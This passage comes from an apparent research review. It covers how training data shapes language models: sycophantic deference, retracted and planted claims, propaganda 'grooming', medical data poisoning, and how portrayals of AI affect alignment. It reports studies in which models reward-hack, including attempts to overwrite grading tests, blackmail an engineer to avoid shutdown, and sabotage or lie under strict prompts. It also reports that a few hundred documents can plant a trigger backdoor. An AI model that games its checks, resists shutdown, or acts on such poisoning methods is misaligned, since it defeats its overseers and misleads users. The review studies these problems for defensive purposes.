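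In Yao and colleagues' test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. A model might reasonably reconsider a low-confidence answer after such an objection, but it has little reason to abandon a high-confidence one. Of the finished models, only Mistral Instruct kept its most confident answers about as reliably as the base models did.

### Remedies and their costs

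Kumar and Chopra reduced deference by removing an "authority" direction from a model's activations. When a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, removing the direction cut how often Qwen3.5 gave that answer from 42.7% to 5.2%. The improvement was smaller in GPT-OSS (from 59.9% to 44.0%) and negligible in Gemma 4. Kumar and Chopra detected no loss of accuracy on two tests of general ability, but the tests were so small that they could have missed losses of 6 to 14 points. They also didn't check whether the models could still learn from a correct source.

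Mammen and colleagues subtracted a direction based on the difference between expert and novice writing styles. This brought accuracy back towards normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, but they don't report what happened when the physician endorsed a right one. If the subtraction removed the effect of both kinds of endorsement in DeepSeek-R1, the model would lose the benefit of hearing from physicians who are usually right.

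Joswin and colleagues found that directions calculated separately for each question reproduced 63 to 82% of the changed answers, but a direction averaged over many questions didn't work. Each separate direction probably contained the hinted letter, which would largely cancel out in the average. Mammen and colleagues avoided this problem because their direction came from texts without hints.

Rewording a prompt is an easier way to reduce deference. A user who writes "they believe" instead of "I believe" will usually influence the model less, but Wang and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, so a correct user might lose influence too. Making a model firmer has a similar drawback. Yao and colleagues point out that it protects wrong answers from correction as well as right ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes adding a constraint during preference training that stops sycophancy from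 rising above the starting model's level, but this would leave any deference the model had already learned.

The right amount of deference also depends on who is using the model. Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should remain open to correction when it is uncertain, while a diagnostic tool for patients should hold its position more firmly. One setting for both would make the model either too resistant to correction from physicians or too quick to defer to patients.

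## Debunked, retracted, satirical and planted claims in deployed systems

Many deployed assistants search the web before they answer, so a false claim in an answer can come from the model's weights or from a page it just retrieved. Only the first case is evidence of what the model learned in training. Auditors can sometimes identify the source by testing the model without web access, or by checking whether the claim appeared before the model's training data ended.

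Audits lack the controls of the experiments described so far. Auditors have no otherwise identical model that never saw the claim, so they can't measure what the claim changed. Companies also update their products without notice. And auditors often choose questions likely to provoke errors, so a failure rate of 20% in an audit doesn't mean a fifth of ordinary answers are wrong.

### Retracted papers

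A retracted paper is one that a journal has withdrawn because of problems found after publication. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three open models without web access had learned about retractions in training. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers and asked whether each was retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

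The models had learned something in training about which papers were retracted, since they flagged 12 to 18% of retracted papers and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of ordinary ones. All three also flagged the same 14 retracted papers, when independent guesses would have produced agreement on fewer than one. But the comparison papers were ordinary articles from eight journals, so the fame of the retracted papers may explain some of the gap.

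The models' knowledge of the retractions seems vague. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma's explanation mentioned fabricated data, while the journal's notice said that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. The models probably didn't infer retractions from flaws in the papers, because when Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in ordinary published articles, they reported some in most articles from every journal.

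The low scores may understate the models' knowledge of retractions. The prompt instructions were to answer from the title and abstract, and the models often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction.

A model that knows a paper was retracted may still not take that into account. In an experiment described in the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, ChatGPT assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned that a paper had been retracted or discredited, and 190 papers received relatively high scores. The experiment can't show whether ChatGPT was unaware of the retractions or ignored them.

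Tools that can search have also done badly. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted medical papers. For each paper, the tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and say whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 papers and Claude for 7. Three tools marketed for scientific research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't do so for any. Microsoft Copilot's topic overviews included 2 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning, the fewest of any tool, and SciSpace's included 8, the most.

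The scoring was strict. ChatGPT 5 got all five questions right for about 53% of papers, which is what a tool would score if it answered each question correctly 88% of the time, independently ($0.88^5 \approx 53\%$). The raters also marked "heavily criticized" as wrong because it doesn't state that the journal retracted the paper. The researchers couldn't determine why the tools failed, but they suspect that some of the research tools rely on databases that miss recent retractions, which would make those errors retrieval failures.

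### Satire and an invented disease

In May 2024, Google's AI-written search summaries included a claim that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day and a suggestion to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. The first came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and the second from an old joke on Reddit. Google's system had retrieved both from the web, so the answers don't show that a model had learned them in training. Google explained that hardly any serious pages discuss eating rocks, and that a geological software company had republished the *Onion* article on its website. Google then limited the use of humorous pages in its summaries. Later tests of satire are scarce, and the Phare safety tests mentioned earlier can't be used to trace a failure to its source.

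In a more recent case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screen use. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review) about it in early 2024. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she lists some of the clues that the preprints were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section states that the entire paper is made up.

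By April 2024, Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Chatbots also suggested it to users who only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström says they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

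She designed the project to show how web text reaches models through training data. But the first answers appeared within months of the posts, and developers usually need longer to collect text, train a model and release it, so live search is a more likely source for those answers, especially in Copilot, which Microsoft had built into its search engine. The direct questions also lacked a control, such as another invented disease that appeared nowhere online. Without one, we can't tell how often a chatbot would have made up a description from the name alone. The symptom questions are better evidence, because a chatbot is very unlikely to have invented the word "bixonimania".

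A peer-reviewed article later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave chatbots a credible source without any of the jokes. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made them more likely to present the disease as real, but she doesn't report measuring the effect. Chatbots still gave inconsistent answers. Futurism reports that ChatGPT described the condition to *Nature* as probably made up, then as real a few days later.

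### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

Governments and their allies have stronger motives for planting claims. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the pro-Russian Pravda network as more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than to reach readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming and disagree about how well it works.

The most recent audit is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots corrected the premise.

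The think tank Demos used more obscure material, taking 50 claims from the website of a fake human rights group, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). It tested five models in English, German and French. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two countries and, with repeats, collected 416 answers.

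| Audit | Systems tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, July 2026 | Six chatbots with web access | About 75% of answers debunked the story |
| Nilsson-Julien on Demos, published July 2026 | Five models | 52% rejected or debunked the claim, and 16.6% could have served the propaganda |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Four chatbots | 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited Pravda sites |
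| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 33% repeated the false claim |

The estimates vary partly because auditors counted different things. When Meta AI wrongly attributed a story to the French magazine *Le Point* but added further down that it could find no official confirmation, NPR didn't count the answer as a debunking. In the Demos audit, 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without telling users that one of the sources was under sanctions. The highest estimates tend to come from audits that count citations. Siskind (2026), in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, found that major AI platforms usually cited propaganda when asked about international conflicts, but an answer can cite a page in order to dispute it. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites used them to support a false claim.

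The choice of questions matters at least as much. Suppose that 1% of users' questions about Ukraine concern obscure falsehoods, and that a chatbot repeats propaganda in 30% of its answers to those and 0.5% of its answers to the rest. An audit of obscure questions alone would report a rate of 30%, while the rate across all questions would be

$$0.01 \times 30\% + 0.99 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.8\%.$$

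Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, reduced this problem by automatically generating questions from samples of documented propaganda and news. They found much lower rates of propaganda in model outputs than small audits had suggested, particularly for questions that resembled ordinary searches.

The versions tested also differ from what most people use. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Google said NPR's questions were rare. Microsoft's search engine no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR sent the company, so repeating the audit would give a different result.

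*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes most chatbot citations of Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce. Chatbots cited the sites almost only when a prompt closely matched a story that other media hadn't covered. This suggests that the citations came from web searches, but it doesn't show that grooming failed. A propagandist who publishes thousands of obscure stories may be trying to fill such gaps. The prompts also couldn't separate the effect of search from that of training.

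NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. Chatbots completely failed to debunk a false story less often than search engines returned a first page whose only relevant links repeated it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. When Claude failed to debunk a story, its answer was more likely to cite state-aligned sites. Those sites may have misled it, or those stories may have had few good sources.

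### Planted text in training data

Auditing training data avoids confusing what a model learned in training with what it found through search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. The model must have learned the text in training, but this doesn't show that it treats the claim as true. A base model would continue an RT article as RT wrote it even if it had learned that RT was unreliable.

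Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them, so being in the archive wasn't enough for a page to be memorized. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended. Some developers, including TildeOpen LLM's, now remove such sites before training. A claim from one of these sites could still enter the training data through a more trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources.

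In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 6,400 documents of Chinese state-coordinated media, then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. Its answers were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. According to the study's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, scripted state media had the strongest effect. Training on unscripted state media or general web text also made the answers more favorable, so part of the shift is not specific to scripted media.

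The same study found that commercial models answer more favorably in Chinese than in English, and Messing, a co-author, reports that current models still do. This comparison can't isolate the effect of state media, because Chinese and English texts differ in many other ways. The study measured how favorable the answers were, not whether the models accepted false claims.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. When the researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. For vaccines, according to details quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, using 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content rose by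 4.8%. The models had no web access, so the errors could not have come from retrieved pages, and the researchers could compare the poisoned models with models trained on clean text. However, these were research models rather than products.

If a single Common Crawl release of 2 billion pages contained all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up 0.002% of it, a dose small enough to be realistic. That is a share of pages rather than tokens, and developers filter the archive before training. DFRLab also cites a 2025 finding that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model, but that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so it is weak evidence of how many documents it takes to implant a belief.

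### Claims that fact-checkers have debunked

NewsGuard regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots tested on ten such claims in January 2026 repeated them more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rate of 35% for August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

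Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between the two tests, developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions, so that rise shouldn't be read as models becoming more gullible. Both changes give chatbots more chances to repeat falsehoods, because they answer questions they would once have declined and can find new false claims online. NewsGuard also tests claims that are currently spreading, which training data may not yet cover. Models seem to handle long-standing myths better, judging by recent models' scores on TruthfulQA.

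The best evidence that debunkings affect what models learn comes from *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a preprint that tested four frontier models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of their 2,268 answers, repeated it in 3% and left the matter unclear in 16%. They rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, and 76% of the others.

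Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, so the gap could partly reflect how much other coverage a story received. But the models also echoed the vocabulary of published corrections when these were available during their training windows. This analysis, which the researchers describe as exploratory, suggests that some of the effect came from training rather than search.

That would fit the finetuning experiments in which warnings on false documents did little. When a false document carries a warning, the rest of the document still presents the claim as true. A fact-check is a separate text that explains why the claim is false and often gives the correct account, so the model has something true to learn instead.

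## Choosing and framing training text about AI

Language models learn about AI, like other subjects, from web text. This text includes news reports of chatbots misbehaving, research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), proposals that other researchers have since rejected, and fiction about rebellious machines. Much of the debate takes place on forums such as LessWrong, where readers vote on posts and comments and can see how many votes an author has received. Curators, who assemble the training text, decide whether to include those votes.

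Framing may matter in two ways when training text is about AI, because the model is one of the things the text describes. A story in which an AI copies itself to avoid deletion could affect what a model believes about AI systems and also serve as an example of how an AI behaves. Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) describes the second concern. Under this hypothesis, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment, training a model to predict posts about why powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals.

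The two effects may respond to different cues. The label "fiction" gives a reader a reason not to believe that the events happened, but the reader can still learn how a certain kind of character acts.

### Examples of good and bad AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to filter out about 9% of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines. Two more models received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices acted well for one model and badly for the other.

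Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but not those in another 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

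| Training text | Scenarios covered by synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the third model's 51% doesn't show a general preference for bad behaviour. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm, since only the good examples changed the answers on scenarios the documents hadn't covered.

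The benefit persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better at this stage than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in later training. According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further finetuning on harmless tasks moved models back towards their earlier rates of misalignment.

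OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested 230,000 of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers used them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code without any safety training. On the questions Tice and colleagues had written, good examples still led to better answers than bad ones, but the gap was smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as one trained on neither. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions did equally well on average.

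The OpenAI researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, the documents' topic mattered more than how they portrayed AI, at least after extensive reinforcement learning.

### Descriptions of reward hacking

A model can also change its behaviour after training on general claims about itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Anthropic's model Claude never does this and another in which it often does. Neither set contained demonstrations, and both used related terms about equally often.

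| Model | Reward hacking before the documents | After "Claude never does this" | After "Claude often does this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The effect of the "often" documents appeared in every model but one, and the researchers couldn't explain the exception. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program. Some smaller effects remained, including more sycophancy in some versions.

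### Documents that explain intended values

Anthropic later used documents to teach values deliberately. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with fictional scenarios in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one such scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers concluded that when safety training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in general.

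The researchers tried to change those expectations with documents discussing Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave) and clearly fictional stories about AIs that act in line with it. A large mixture of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller experiment, stories alone also reduced misbehaviour, so presenting a story as fiction did not stop it from influencing behaviour. The researchers did not test the same stories presented as fact, so we can't tell whether the fictional framing weakened the effect.

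In a separate experiment with example conversations, the assistant's reasons seemed to matter more than its actions. Training on about 10,000 cases in which the assistant declined to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got these fuller answers by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions about qualities such as honesty and deference, so the answers may also have been better in other ways.

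Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes similar work on Gemini 3 Flash. Early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The team also removed two common patterns from its documents, generic praise that read like propaganda and a plot in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that Gemini was right all along. The team thought this plot taught a muddled lesson. The team did not test each change separately.

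### When later examples disagree

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a few contrary examples can undo the effect of a very large number of documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a fair-allocation charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%.

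In conversation, however, both versions of the model knew the charter and endorsed it about equally. A curator who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The same study tested whether documents could teach rules that finetuning never demonstrated. Finetuning covered five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and 19% if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when the documents contained general descriptions instead of demonstrations of those two clauses.

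These results may help explain why Anthropic's documents had lasting effects and OpenAI's mostly didn't. After training on its documents, Anthropic used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI used only mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. This explanation is an inference, because the companies also used different documents, models and tests.

None of these studies varied standing and argument quality separately. Tice and colleagues mixed research papers, news articles and science fiction in the same training set, and their documents usually gave the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Hu and colleagues changed what the documents claimed about Claude, but presented both claims as true. Kutasov and colleagues compared several styles of document and got the best results from ones that resembled ordinary web pages or discussed the constitution freely, but those styles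 also differed in variety and content. Their comparison of actions with reasons comes closest to testing argument quality, but it included no bad reasons.

### One refuted claim, rewritten five ways

Suppose a curator finds this sentence in an old blog post: "The bigger a language model gets, the less truthful it becomes." The sentence fairly summarized the 2021 TruthfulQA results, but that trend has since reversed, so the claim is now wrong as a general rule.

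| Option | What the training text would contain |
|---|---|
| Remove it | Nothing, because the curator deletes the sentence |
| Label it | "Outdated claim: the bigger a language model gets, the less truthful it becomes." |
| Restate the correct claim | "The most capable language models often score highest on TruthfulQA." |
| Add the reasons | "In 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, probably because they had learned more of people's misconceptions. By 2025 the most capable models often did best, partly because of better post-training. Size alone doesn't determine how truthful a model is." |
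| Surround it with consistent evidence | The version with reasons, plus dated test results, a textbook passage and a forum discussion that all agree with it |

No one has tested these five versions against each other, so the comparison below relies on experiments with other claims.

Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, which gives filtering some direct support. The filtered model also did almost as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of ability. But those tests are a poor measure of how well a model can answer questions about AI safety, and a model that can't explain deception may be less useful to people who study it. Tice and colleagues still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

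Filtering one document at a time can also miss what documents imply together. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, writes that models can combine individually harmless clues and infer a much broader character. It is doubtful that individual writers help by censoring themselves. In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, one reader argued that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of other tokens, while another wanted website owners to block the programs that collect training text.

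In the example, deletion would remove the valid 2021 result along with the faulty generalization. It would also remove a narrower claim that could still be true, namely that larger models learn more misconceptions during pretraining but post-training then corrects them. No study has measured the effect of removing only refuted claims about AI.

Plain warnings mostly failed to stop models from learning plausible false claims during finetuning, so labelling text "outdated" might do little. A label seems to work only if the model has learned what it means. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that meaningless prompts were not very effective at containing bad behaviour. Its own version of inoculation prompting first teaches the model a new word for the unwanted trait, then uses that word alone as the instruction.

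Even a label that works may only hide the behavior it marks. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, models that saw the "quarantine" word again misbehaved about as much as an untreated model given the same prompt. Labels that forbid a behavior can also backfire. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, strict prompts against reward hacking had that effect, and Anthropic instead tried telling models during training that reward hacking was allowed.

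Labels could still be useful if someone includes them in later prompts. When Fan and colleagues put the highest quality score before test questions, a model trained with such scores improved only very slightly, from 46.6% to 47.0%. The main risk of labels is false confidence. A curator who labels the blog post "false" instead of "outdated" would wrongly imply that it was inaccurate in 2021, and a model might infer that bigger models are always more truthful. The effect of labeling AI text throughout pretraining is untested.

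There is better evidence for stating the correct claim directly. *Believe It or Not* tested this with synthetic document finetuning, starting from poor documents that contradicted the intended claim, supported it only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each increased the model's belief substantially, while making the documents look more realistic mattered much less. Published fact-checks may work for a similar reason.

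But the claims in those SDF documents were false, so clear restatement implants false claims as well as true ones. A short correction also leaves out the conditions under which it holds. For example, "The most capable models often score highest" doesn't indicate when it stops being true or whether it applies before post-training. The experiments with the charter and with Gemini also showed that a model can learn a correct claim without acting on it.

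The fall from 15% to 3% in Anthropic's experiment supports adding reasons when the aim is to shape behaviour. This may not apply to factual beliefs, because no one has compared documents that give good and bad reasons for the same claim about AI. Adding reasons can also have unintended effects. Some of the documents in which Claude never hacks its reward included the argument that serving the user is the best way to maximize reward. After training on that set, the largest model hacked less but reasoned explicitly about reward in 2.2% of its answers, up from 0.5%.

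In the example, the reasons preserve the 2021 result and explain what changed. A model can also apply them to a new case, such as a large model that has had no post-training. Giving reasons takes more work, because the curator has to understand the dispute well enough to explain it fairly. A confident but mistaken explanation could do more harm than a deletion.

**Surrounding a claim with consistent evidence** is probably the most powerful way to change a belief. *Believe It or Not* found that varied documents worked better than plain explanatory text. Variety mattered most for implausible claims. With the amount of training held constant, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief in one such claim from 80% to 50%, but made little difference for more plausible ones.

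The influence of consistent text is also a risk, because a model that sees only such text has little basis for noticing a shared error. In the arithmetic experiments, models showed no general preference for correct answers over a consistent false rule. If 40,000 documents all contained the claim that size has nothing to do with truthfulness, they could suppress the narrower claim about pretraining as effectively as they would the original mistake. Anthropic partly addresses this risk in its instructions for writing constitution documents by requesting critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones.

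Large sets of similar documents can also damage a model's abilities. The documents that Tice and colleagues added lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Google DeepMind often saw severe losses before changing its methods. In one case, examples meant to teach the model when to ask for clarification were each reasonable, but together they taught it to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

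For a refuted claim like this one, it seems best to start with a dated correction that gives reasons, and to add varied documents if the model keeps repeating the error. This judgment is based on indirect evidence.

### Whether models should see status cues

A curator of forum debates also has to decide whether to keep votes, authors' reputations and notes such as "most researchers reject this". No one appears to have published an experiment comparing models trained on the same debates with and without these cues.

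One reason to keep votes in the training text is that they carry information the text alone may not. A rejected alignment proposal can be as well written as an accepted one, and its flaw may have come to light only in a later reply. If a model can't detect the flaw, the votes can still indicate that experts did. Hiding the votes also wouldn't stop a model from using status, because it could still infer an author's standing from their style, which may be a worse guide.

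The opposing worry is that a model will learn to predict what a community approves of, including its errors. Votes also reflect an author's fame and how many people saw a post. Alignment is a young field, and some of its unpopular arguments may turn out to be right.

Votes on a forum could weaken a model's incentive to learn to judge arguments. Suppose that half the arguments are sound, that votes correctly indicate whether an argument is sound 90% of the time, and that later text shows which ones were sound. Without votes, a model that judges arguments perfectly can save 1 bit per argument in predicting that later text. With votes, judging the arguments saves only about 0.47 bits, by the same entropy formula as for reliable and unreliable texts, because the votes already provide the rest of the information. About 70% of the remaining saving comes from cases where the votes are wrong, so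 training still rewards a model for recognizing a sound but unpopular argument. If later text just repeats the majority's verdict, however, recognizing such an argument doesn't improve the model's predictions. This is an inference from how training scores predictions, and no one has measured it on real debates.

The experiment with random tags partly supports the worry, because a tag with a good record could outweigh direct evidence against its definitions. But changing the apparent credibility of people and institutions made little difference in SDF. Status cues may therefore matter most when a model has seen them prove reliable many times, as it probably has with votes on a large forum.

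The closest published debate concerns whether models will distrust synthetic documents. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a capable model could recognize that stories about good AIs were made up and come to distrust the people who wrote them. A commenter replied that source reliability had hardly affected synthetic document finetuning, and that developers could simply tell the model what the stories are for. The post's author supported telling the model, but pointed out that the evidence on source reliability comes from about 20 million tokens of finetuning, whereas Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion tokens of synthetic text. The author also admits that the evidence for the danger is weak.

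Curators could record who rejected a proposal, when and why, and include the best reply from its defenders, rather than giving only a score or no information at all. A model could then learn that the proposal was unpopular without losing the arguments it would need to judge whether the majority was right. The experiments that included reasons make this approach plausible, but it still needs a direct test in which some unpopular arguments are sound and the popular objections to them are wrong.
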